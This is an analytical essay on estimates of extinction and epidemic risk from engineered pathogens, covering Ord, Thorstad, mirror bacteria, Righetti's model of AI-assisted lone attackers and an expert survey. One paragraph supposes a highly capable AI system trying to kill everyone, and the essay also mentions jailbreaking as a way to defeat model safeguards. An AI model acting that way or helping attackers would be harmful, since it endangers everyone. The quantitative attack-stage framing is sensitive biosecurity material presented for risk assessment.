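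Superforecasters generally have better records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. When 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so the results don't give a reason to trust either group more on extinction.

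Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Forecasters who expected slower AI progress may also have expected slower progress in AI-assisted biology. If so, their 2022 estimates for engineered pathogens are probably somewhat low for today. But better AI mainly affects how soon someone could create a dangerous pathogen, and the largest disagreement was about whether anyone would survive it.

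Discussion didn't settle the disagreement, since between the first survey and the last the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens by a factor of about ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly. Waiting won't settle it either. *the extinction tournament* points out that surviving until 2100 would barely distinguish between different forecasts of extinction from AI, and it would distinguish even less for pathogens, because the probabilities are lower. Survival is 99.99% likely if the superforecasters are right and 99% likely if the experts are.

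With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about a million expected deaths a year, while the superforecasters' 0.01% amounts to about 10,000. Their 0.8% chance of a global catastrophe implies at least 80,000 a year, so most of the expected deaths on their view come from catastrophes that leave survivors. Someone who accepts their figures should care mainly about those catastrophes, unless they also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

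Millett and Snyder-Beattie include future generations in the cost of extinction. They assume that humanity could otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, so extinction would cost 16 million billion years of life. Even their lowest estimates of the risk then justify spending money to prevent it. When they discount future benefits by 1% to 5% a year, the two extrapolations give a cost of more than $100,000 per year of life, which is worse value than ordinary healthcare, but the 2% estimate from the conference survey still gives good value. Preventing extinction can therefore be a priority in its own right even at a low estimate of the risk if distant generations count equally, but someone who cares mostly about people alive now would need a fairly high estimate.

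### Thorstad's critique of Ord

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) searches Ord's chapter on pandemics for the argument behind the 1 in 30 estimate and concludes that Ord never gives an adequate one.

Thorstad begins with the great plagues, which Ord describes as evidence of humanity's resilience. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it reached, and European civilisation recovered. Ord also argues from the fossil record that natural causes can't have had more than a 0.1% chance per century of wiping us out, because otherwise humanity and similar species would not have lasted as long as they have. Thorstad adds that there is only one confirmed case of a disease driving a mammal extinct, a species of rat on Christmas Island. He accepts this evidence and asks why anyone who starts from it would estimate a high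 risk of extinction.

To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach remote communities and kill the rare people with genetic resistance before anyone found a way to stop it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists these obstacles among a sceptic's good reasons to think extinction unlikely. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts that biological disasters could be global catastrophes but questions whether they pose a significant risk of extinction. A few groups that stayed out of contact for long enough would be enough for humanity to survive, even if every government failed.

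Thorstad mainly objects that Ord describes alarming facts without showing how they could lead to extinction. Ord discusses laboratory leaks, but a leak that caused another 1918 influenza would not end humanity. Ord says that the Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, but not how far it fell short of its aims. Thorstad quotes an expert's judgement that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even a battle. As for cheaper biotechnology, Ord asks what will happen when people like the members of Aum Shinrikyo can cause a pandemic. Thorstad replies that this question is not an argument. He also denies that Aum wanted to destroy humanity, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that it did.

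Thorstad wrote that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe. One reader commented under his article that we should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far more lethal than COVID-19, which is clearly the better comparison. The reader also noted that Ord was writing about the whole century. What Soviet scientists failed to do with the technology of 1985 is weak evidence about what people could do in 2085, and there can't be any direct evidence about 2085 yet. Another reader said that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so it isn't obvious whether the risk will rise or fall, and that he still found Ord's 3% ad hoc.

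Thorstad also says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim. His evidence in this article is a few publications, including one in which Catherine Jefferson and colleagues describe terrorism with radically new pathogens as a myth. The arguments are serious and come from people who know the field, but a few publications don't show what most experts think. The tournament's biorisk experts, who weren't representative either, gave an estimate of 1%, which is much closer to Ord's than to a sceptic's. Nobody has a good measure of what the typical biosecurity specialist thinks about extinction.

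Thorstad is right that readers can't check the 1 in 30 estimate, and they shouldn't treat it as a measurement. His case for a very low number is weaker. He points out that some risks are as small as 1 in 10 billion or less, but to be that confident about engineered pandemics, we would have to know that nothing biotechnology might produce in the next hundred years could kill everyone. Without an argument for a high figure, the risk is still uncertain, and he doesn't offer a figure of his own.

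### What deliberate engineering could change

The evidence from plagues and fossils concerns diseases that evolved naturally. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly may have less chance to spread, so evolution often selects against the deadliest combinations of traits. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that no known disease has all the traits it would need to cause extinction, but they argue that different diseases have reached the extremes of these traits separately, and that engineering might combine them in one pathogen.

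This weakens the argument from history but doesn't show that such a disease is possible. A change that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one way can make it less dangerous in another, and biologists can't predict those effects well. The pathogen would also start evolving again after its release, and selection might favour milder forms over many generations of spread. The experts' ratio of 3 to 1 makes sense only if engineers could overcome most of these problems. The superforecasters' ratio implies only a remote chance that they could.

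An attacker might also release several diseases instead of one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point to Native American peoples who were exposed to several European diseases without immunity. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%. These losses show that nothing in human biology limits deaths to the level of the Black Death. But a loss of 98% worldwide would leave about 160 million people. Someone who thinks that releasing several diseases could cause extinction needs a further reason to believe that the remaining 2% would die too.

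People who survive a disease may still die if society collapses and food, power and medicine run out. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* says a pandemic that doesn't kill everyone could still do so much damage that civilisation never recovers. Ord includes this outcome in his estimate and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining risk from natural pandemics. Europe's recovery from the Black Death may be a poor guide, because a modern city depends on distant suppliers far more than a medieval town did.

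On the other hand, a pandemic kills people without destroying buildings, tools, books or farmland. Survivors would have more of these per person than before, and centuries to rebuild. Collapse would be permanent only if no surviving group ever rebuilt. Thorstad objects that Ord gives no argument that this would happen, and the objection seems right. Ord's definition is easier to meet than the tournament's because it includes permanent collapse, but nobody knows how much easier.

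### Lone attackers, states and AI systems

The people most likely to want human extinction are not the ones most able to cause it. A lone attacker might have the motive that Kaufman describes, but if no existing disease could kill everyone, the attacker would have to create something worse than any natural disease, with no safe way to test it. This would be much harder than causing an epidemic that kills 10,000 people.

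For this reason, AI could make lone attackers more dangerous without making extinction much more likely. If AI helps more people do what experts already know how to do, it raises the chance of epidemics that humanity could survive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has a similar worry, quoted in Transformer, that if there is an easy way to kill millions of people, somebody will eventually use it. Millions of deaths would be a disaster, but 10 million people are about 0.1% of humanity. To raise the risk of extinction substantially, AI would have to help people invent things that experts can't make today.

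Researchers disagree about whether weak attackers or large programmes pose the greater risk. Sandberg and Nelson argued in 2020 that so many people could now misuse biotechnology that those who each pose a tiny threat together account for most of the danger. Montague (2023) disputes this, arguing that a truly high-consequence weapon needs a research and development programme, which leaves a large footprint that intelligence agencies can look for. Both could be right if lone attackers would cause most of the smaller epidemics but anything that threatened extinction would require an organisation.

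States have the resources, but *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites histories that record seven biological weapons programmes before 1945 and nine more between then and 1994, with no evidence that any of them tried to build a weapon that could end humanity. A government would risk losing its own population and territory. Ord suggests, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that a government might build such a weapon as a deterrent, to guarantee that nobody would survive if it were attacked. Thorstad replies that nuclear weapons already deter enemies and are much easier to aim. A deterrent also has to be credible, and it is hard to see how a government could demonstrate this weapon.

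An accidental release is more plausible than a deliberate one, because an accident doesn't require anybody to want extinction. The Soviet programme had lethal accidents. A state that made an extremely dangerous pathogen without intending to use it would still have to contain it for as long as the pathogen existed. Ord's estimate and the tournament's would also cover such an accident, although it would not be a deliberate epidemic.

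An AI system far more capable than today's could have the ability of a large programme without a state's reasons for restraint, since it couldn't catch the disease and would have no population to protect. It might also remain active after the epidemic. This is especially important for the last step, because people in remote places may escape a pathogen, but an AI system trying to kill everyone could then use other means. If the tournament's experts had this in mind, it would help explain their 3 to 1 ratio. Their forecast would then be partly about an AI takeover, and adding it to a separate estimate of takeover would count the same deaths twice.

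### Mirror life

"Confronting risks of mirror life", a paper by 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024, warned of a danger that earlier estimates had not publicly considered: mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems identify invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that it could escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants.

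No one can make a mirror bacterium today. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade and a large research effort, and they recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not estimate the probability of extinction. They inferred much of their case from how ordinary organisms and immune systems work, and researchers can't test it directly without making a mirror bacterium.

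If the inference is right, several reasons to expect survivors become weaker. Isolation protects people from a disease that passes from person to person, but it would do less against an organism that could live in the environment. Rare genetic resistance might not help either, and damage to crops and animals would make it harder for survivors to feed themselves. The tournament took place two years before the warning, so its medians probably don't reflect this possibility. A superforecaster who gave a ratio of 80 to 1 because some people always escape an epidemic would have reason to reconsider it for mirror life.

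Scientists continued discussing mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Mirror-image molecules can't reproduce by themselves, and some could be useful as medicines, so much of the debate has been about which research to stop and which to allow. Because the warning came early, governments and funders have a chance to prevent the danger before anyone can create it. Mirror life is also a poor reason to fear lone attackers in the next few years, because even the best laboratories in the world can't yet make it.

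## How many deaths a year might AI-assisted lone attackers add?

Lone attackers can't make mirror bacteria, but a few might be able to make a virus that scientists already know how to make. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, built a model of how often such people might cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He estimates more capable AI would raise the yearly probability from 0.15% now to 1.05%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

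The higher figures apply to an AI system that passes two hypothetical tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a known virus within three months in a working laboratory. In the second, graduates use AI to write attack plans, and judges chosen by the US national security community give the plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in an earlier study. Righetti's figures also assume the AI system has no added safeguards, because he wanted to show how much safeguards would be worth.

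### Multiplying the stages of an attack

The model has six factors:

Deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Righetti estimates them separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for STEM graduates, and for everyone else who could afford the equipment. An arrow in the table marks a value that changes with AI.

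| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get past operational obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
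| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Without AI, 20% of the 150,000 biology PhDs could make a virus and 67% of those would get past the other obstacles, which leaves about 20,000 people. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of an attack is 0.6% a year. One attack in five causes an epidemic, so this group adds 0.12 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. The other two groups bring the total to 0.16%, and multiplying by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year. With the AI values, the same calculation gives a yearly probability of 1.1% and 28,400 expected deaths.

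The probabilities match the published ones, but the deaths are twice as high. The difference comes from the kind of average Righetti reports, which affects how we should read his results.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach for AI risks in general, which is to estimate the risk without AI first and then estimate how AI would change each factor. Dividing a risk into stages helps people find where they disagree, since two experts with very different totals may differ on only one factor.

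Multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage can also give a number that is much too low. Each probability has to apply to the people who passed the earlier stages, and they tend to be more skilled than the average would-be attacker. Suppose that 10% of would-be attackers are skilled and have a 50% chance of passing each of two stages, while the rest have a 1% chance at each. The average chance of passing each stage is then 5.9%, and multiplying 5.9% by itself gives 0.35%. But 2.5% would actually pass both stages, about seven times as many, because about 85% of the people who reach the second stage are skilled.

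Righetti tried to allow for this by raising his estimate of graduates' chance of operational success, but he gives it as 50% in his discussion, 33% in his summary table and 26% in his detailed tables. (The tables label this row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculations use it as the share who succeed.) The risk rises sevenfold with AI if we use 26%, eightfold with 33% and tenfold with 50%.

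### How many people could do it

The number of people is the easiest factor to estimate. Righetti started with US statistics on how many people earn each kind of degree every year. He added up the graduates still of working age, allowed for skills that go out of date, removed people who couldn't afford the equipment and scaled the result up to the world. For biology PhDs, this gave about 100,000, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with other sources.

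Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed. A 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, which relied on 12 experts, gave novices a 0 to 5% chance and highly skilled people 55 to 75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. Righetti settled on 1% and 20%, with ranges of 0.1 to 4% and 5 to 50%.

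These percentages account for people who give up. Using past terrorist plots and the survey, he estimated that about a third of people who work for one month would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people keep to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. The median survey respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most graduates who succeed without AI would therefore be among the few who keep going for a year or more. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit within months.

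This is a problem when he applies the trial result to attackers. Participants in the trial would have a working laboratory and be paid to succeed, so they would probably persist longer than most attackers. Yet he adds the full ten percentage points to the success rate of graduates who attempt an attack. If only a third of attackers last three months and only they benefit, the rise would be closer to three points. With everything else unchanged, the risk would then rise a little over fourfold instead of sevenfold. But attackers who worked longer than three months could gain more than the trial showed.

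Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory work, such as staying undetected. Nobody has measured it for this kind of attack, so Righetti compared it with other difficult plots. About a fifth of the recorded attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons succeeded. Of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 2 injured the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies succeeded. These comparisons suggest that many attackers would fail at this stage, but we can't tell from them whether the share who succeed is nearer 20% or 50%.

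AI doesn't change this factor in the model, even though the second test is about planning. Righetti assumes that AI would help people plan but would also help less capable people get through the laboratory stage, and that these effects roughly cancel out because the less capable people would be more likely to fail later.

### How many would try

The weakest part of Righetti's model is intent, meaning the number of capable people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to turn a virus into a weapon. The evidence on laboratory success and on whether an attack would spread is also poor. Trials could improve the evidence on laboratory success, but Righetti expects intent to be harder to estimate than any other factor. Intelligence agencies may know more about it than the public does.

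He first looked at past attackers who might have chosen a contagious disease if they could have, and found about two comparable cases among STEM graduates in 30 years. Second, he considered other kinds of extreme violence. Airline pilots have attempted murder-suicide with a passenger plane at least six times since 1970, or about one attempt a year for every 3 million pilots, and he thinks attempts to start an epidemic are at least ten times rarer. Third, he estimated how many people hold beliefs that could justify starting an epidemic, partly from the size of online communities, and how often people with other extreme beliefs become violent.

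His final estimates are 0.3 a year per million biology PhDs and 0.03 a year per million graduates. Each 90% range runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate.

These estimates look high against his own evidence. At the rate he uses for graduates, about 18 of the 20 million graduates would try in 30 years, compared with the two cases he found. His rate for PhDs is about the same as the pilots' rate, which he considers at least ten times too high for would-be attackers in general. An appendix to his report gives the chance that any given person would try as about one in a billion a year, a thirtieth of the rate he uses for graduates.

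There are reasons to set the estimate higher than the record. Police don't have to report every plot they stop, and some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people in the United States who intend to use one particular poison is more than 30 times the public figure. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a quiet period doesn't guarantee that the next one will be quiet.

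Righetti assumes that biology PhDs would attempt attacks at a higher rate because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed, which could make an attempt seem more worthwhile. This is plausible, but of the 11 people who reviewed his model, four thought technically trained people were less prone to extremism and two thought they were more prone to it.

### From an attack to an epidemic

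A released pathogen might infect a few people and die out. Righetti puts the chance that it kills more than 10,000 people at about 20%. He multiplies three rough probabilities, which are a 40% chance that at least one design scientists already know of could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a design, and an 80% chance that it would then spread despite attempts to contain it. The product is 16%, which he rounds up. Much of the evidence comes from private conversations, and he published fewer details than for the other factors because the subject is sensitive.

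Unlike the other two probabilities, the 40% concerns something that is the same for every attacker, which is whether a suitable design is already known. If none is known, even a thousand capable attackers would fail unless somebody discovered something new. If one is, each attack would have about a 40% chance of causing an epidemic. This doesn't change the average risk, but it means we can't treat ten attacks as ten independent chances.

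Righetti based his estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics, using sources that included work by Marani and colleagues and by Glennerster and colleagues. Their figures are for deaths per year, so he assumed that an epidemic lasts two years. Most of the resulting averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. His own estimate is 2.5 million, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

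An attacker might look for something deadlier than a typical natural disease, or might have to use whatever is easiest to make. The experts in the survey thought human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100 million people were much less likely than the history of natural epidemics would imply. If they are right, the natural record overstates the average toll of an attack.

### The results, and which average they use

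Righetti combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values together and repeated this 100,000 times. The figures in brackets below span the middle 90% of the results.

| Scenario | People able to carry out an attack | Yearly probability of an epidemic attack | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI capabilities | 89,000 [23,000 to 405,000] | 0.15% [0.02% to 1.4%] | 2,000 [146 to 35,000] |
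| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 981,000 [206,000 to 4.87 million] | 1.05% [0.15% to 12.75%] | 14,000 [1,000 to 305,000] |
| AI also helps to discover viruses | 981,000 [206,000 to 4.87 million] | 1.3% [0.17% to 14.63%] | 52,000 [4,000 to 985,000] |

Righetti's shorter web summary gives a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths. Those probabilities match the reviewers' medians, not his own estimates in the full report.

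The same unknowns affect the estimates with and without AI, so the large overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. If people are ten times less willing to attack than estimated, the risk is ten times lower in both rows and the relative increase is still sevenfold.

In the last row, the number of capable people stays the same and the yearly probability rises only slightly. Most of the extra deaths come from Righetti's assumption that a newly discovered virus would kill 10 million people on average instead of 2.5 million. He also raises the chance that an attack causes an epidemic from 20% to 30%. Multiplying the central values for this scenario gives a yearly probability of 1.7% and about 170,000 deaths a year, more than three times the published figure.

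The published figures are medians. Righetti calls the 2,000 deaths a median when he discusses the simulation, and his main chart shows the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The results are heavy-tailed, so the mean is much higher than the median.

For example, if we fit a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities, to his range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. The calculation from the table used an average close to that mean, whereas the simulation's median depends on the lower median death toll. This accounts for most of the gap between the table's 4,100 deaths and the simulation's 2,000.

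The mean is the right average for a decision based on expected deaths. If Righetti's final results follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 8,000 deaths a year without the new AI capabilities and 58,000 with AI help in the laboratory and with planning. The estimates of 4,100 and 28,400 each fall between the median and the mean because most of his central values are close to means, but his value for intent is a median.

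These means depend on the top of each range, where the evidence is thinnest, so they are less stable than the medians. The relative increase is about sevenfold whichever average we use, but the absolute increase is 12,000 deaths a year using medians, 24,000 using the central values and about 50,000 using means.

### Why ten times as many capable people means seven times the risk

In the simulation, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises roughly tenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises by a smaller factor because most of the additional people belong to groups that are less likely to try an attack.

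| Group | Capable people | Contribution to the yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 → 40,000 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 → 572,000 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Others | 52,000 → 520,000 | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| Total | 124,000 → 1.13 million | 0.16% → 1.14% |

Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and AI only doubles the number who are capable. The number of capable graduates rises 11-fold, and Righetti also assumes that they become twice as willing to try, so their contribution rises 22-fold, though from a low level. Across all three groups, the average capable person is about a quarter less likely to attack than before, so a ninefold rise in capable people produces a sevenfold rise in risk.

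Ability and intent multiply because an attack requires both. Righetti changed each factor separately for graduates, then changed both together. Raising their chance of laboratory success from 1% to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising the share who intend an attack to one per million left it below 33,000. Raising both pushed it above 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier and this encourages more people to try, studying only the change in ability will miss much of the danger.

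The link between the two is still a guess. A trial of graduates would measure their laboratory success, but not whether AI makes anyone more willing to kill. Righetti also assumes that AI would double PhDs' laboratory success and raise other people's tenfold. The table below shows how changing one of his assumptions affects the central result.

| Assumption | Yearly probability without AI | With AI | Relative increase |
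|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7-fold |
| AI improves everyone's ability but not their intent | 0.16% | 0.69% | 4-fold |
| AI improves only graduates' laboratory success | 0.16% | 0.47% | 3-fold |
| Biology PhDs are no more willing than graduates are without AI | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17-fold |
| Graduates and others are 30 times less willing | 0.12% | 0.27% | 2-fold |

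The last two rows change only the assumption about who wants to attack. If biologists are unlikely to attack, the baseline is very low and AI multiplies it many times. If almost all willing attackers are biologists, AI adds little, because many of them could succeed without it. A sevenfold increase therefore depends on a particular split of willing attackers between the groups, for which there is hardly any evidence.

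### What the reviewers thought

Righetti paid six experts and five superforecasters to review the model and give their own estimates. The experts included specialists in terrorism, biology and biosecurity, and he chose people with different published views. He advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task.

| Group | Yearly probability of an epidemic attack | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
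| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.05% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| Six experts, median | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The experts expected a much smaller relative increase than he did. Their probability tripled, but their expected deaths rose by only 40%. They thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while he estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Their 90% range for deaths with AI was 500 to 550,000, even wider than his.

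The probability tripled but deaths barely rose. This could be chance, since these are separate medians from only six people. It could also be that AI mainly adds less skilled attackers, who may cause smaller epidemics. At least one reviewer expected a biologist to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as a graduate. In the model, if epidemics caused by non-biologists were a tenth as deadly, deaths would rise less than threefold instead of sevenfold, while the rise in probability would stay the same.

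The experts' estimate rose to 68,000 deaths a year if AI also helped people discover new viruses, above Righetti's 52,000. So they were less worried than he was about AI spreading existing skills, but at least as worried about it helping people discover new viruses.

The reviewers disagreed widely. For some factors, two of them gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. One reviewer couldn't see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought it would have a stronger effect than most people expect. Three considered raising their estimates of intent but found that too speculative. Several doubted that laboratory and operational success could be separated, and one complained of losing track of their own view while working through the stages.

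The similar medians, which Righetti presents as support for his estimate, support it only weakly. The reviewers read his reasoning before making their own forecasts, which probably pulled their answers towards his. He acknowledges this, and accepted the risk of influencing them in order to give them more information. The survey of 46 experts avoided this problem, but he used it for some of his inputs, so its agreement with his results isn't fully independent either.

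### What the estimate leaves out

Righetti's total covers only lone attackers. A state or larger group that used AI to create something new could do more harm than any lone attacker could.

He also leaves out agents that don't spread from person to person. He says most terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 used such agents, and that nine people died in total. Reaching 1,000 deaths a year would require more than ten attacks annually that each killed over 100 people, and he expects society would respond after the first few. A very large attack with a non-contagious agent could kill as many people as a pandemic, but he thinks only a better-resourced group could manage it.

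The total counts only deaths, not illness or lost schooling. Righetti uses a US government value of $8.75 million per life, so 12,000 extra deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion. At the $1.3 million per life that Glennerster and colleagues used for the whole world, the same deaths would come to about $16 billion.

He concludes that the baseline risk from lone attackers is far below other public health priorities. This holds even if we use the mean of 8,000 deaths a year instead of the median of 2,000, because the lower of the main estimates for natural epidemics is about 240,000. With AI, the median rises to 14,000, only 6% of that estimate, but the mean rises to 58,000, nearly a quarter of it. Measured by average deaths, the increase could therefore be a serious public health problem, although a smaller one than natural epidemics.

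Righetti writes that the risk in his AI scenarios "demands action, but not overreaction". He favours safeguards aimed at dangerous uses, such as blocking certain requests with filters, removing hazardous material from training data and restricting access to some capabilities. He compares this to governments requiring seatbelts instead of banning driving. He limits this advice to AI systems that stay within his scenarios, and warns that a system passing his tests could be an early sign that later ones will be able to design far deadlier pathogens.

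## What did the largest expert survey forecast?

In a study released in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the total risk directly, rather than building it up from the stages of an attack as Righetti did. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI gained certain abilities. Righetti is one of the survey's 13 authors, so the two projects aren't fully separate.

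### Who answered and what they forecast

The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 78% had a doctorate. 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only, and 17% in laboratory biology only.

Participants gave one forecast that assumed nothing about AI, and others for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of capability by early 2026. Some scenarios defined that level by test scores, and others by what people could do with AI's help, such as half of non-experts becoming able to make a known virus.

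| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

Some of the other scenarios led to forecasts of about the same size. The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

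The test result led to a slightly higher forecast than the third scenario, which is odd because a test score is only indirect evidence of a dangerous ability. If half of non-experts could make a virus, that would be direct evidence. Perhaps the experts thought that an AI system this good at troubleshooting would also help trained people. Or they may have just picked a number a few times higher than their first answer whenever a scenario sounded alarming. In Righetti's model, adding ten percentage points to graduates' success rate in the laboratory and giving other groups some help multiplies the risk by seven. The surveyed experts multiplied it by only about four for a much larger change in ability.

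The safeguards in the last row have two parts. First, governments would require the most capable models to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and companies would protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training). Second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, they lower the forecast by 0.85 percentage points, which is about 90% of the 0.95-point increase. They also bring the forecast close to 0.3% in a milder scenario, where AI enables 10% of non-experts to make a virus.

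Screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the total risk could end up near 0.3% even if some AI-assisted attackers still got through. A forecast of 0.4% therefore doesn't mean that the safeguards would stop nearly all AI-assisted attacks. The forecast also assumes that the measures exist and cover the models that matter, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

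### Why expected deaths must be above the minimum

The minimums in the table are based on 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the smallest toll that counts, so the true average must be higher. If nine in ten such epidemics killed just over 100,000 people and one in ten killed 10 million, the average would be about 1.1 million. Expected deaths for the year would then be about 3,300 with no assumption about AI and 16,000 if AI matched the virologists. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would be 7,500 and 37,500, respectively.

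The median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey by the same institute. It asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

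We can work out from these three figures that the mean forecast was at least 0.33%. It could have been much higher, because the figures don't limit how high the top quarter of forecasts went. If a single forecaster had answered 20% instead of 1%, the mean would have risen by a quarter of a percentage point. We can't convert these forecasts into a minimum number of deaths, because an outbreak could qualify through economic damage alone.

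### How much of the risk is bioterrorism

Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to cover accidental as well as intentional releases, so their 0.3% forecast includes accidents as well as bioterrorism. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's response to COVID-19, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate programme. Such a release would count as human-caused even though nobody had carried out an attack.

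The 2022 tournament asked about laboratory escapes separately. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected fewer than one escape with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050. But an average of one escape in 28 years would be 3.6% a year, which is well above the 0.3%, so the forecast doesn't show how much of the 0.3% comes from accidents.

The follow-up survey gives a better clue. Its forecasters considered possible results of a future trial in which novices with AI attempt basic laboratory tasks. Their median forecast for the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The risk rises roughly in a straight line, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novices who succeed. If we extend this line to a trial in which no novices succeed, the risk would be about 0.2%.

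On that reading, roughly two-thirds of the 0.3% comes from sources other than novices, such as accidents, states or trained attackers. This is a rough inference from three medians, and the forecasters may not have reasoned this way.

The proportional increase in terrorism risk that the survey implies depends on how much of the 0.3% comes from accidents. If accidents made up 0.2 percentage points of it and AI didn't change them, AI that matched the virologists would raise the probability of a deliberate epidemic from 0.1% to 1.3%. That is a 13-fold increase instead of a fivefold one, though the absolute increase would still be 1.2 percentage points. But AI might raise the risk of accidents too, if it encouraged more people to attempt dangerous research.

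### The test that AI passed early

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capability levels in the survey's scenarios between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought it would match the top team of virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The Forecasting Research Institute found this by comparing the model with human virologists, in a study it ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. AI had probably also reached another of the levels, a strong score on long-answer questions about biological threats.

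An error of more than five years, in a forecast only a few months old, is good evidence that these experts didn't understand how fast AI was improving. The error also affects the 0.3% forecast, which made no assumption about AI and so averaged over possible futures. For example, an expert might have put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026 and 0.2% if it didn't, with an 8% chance of a pass, for an overall forecast of 0.3%. Once AI had passed, that expert should have moved to 1.5%, unless other news suggested a lower risk.

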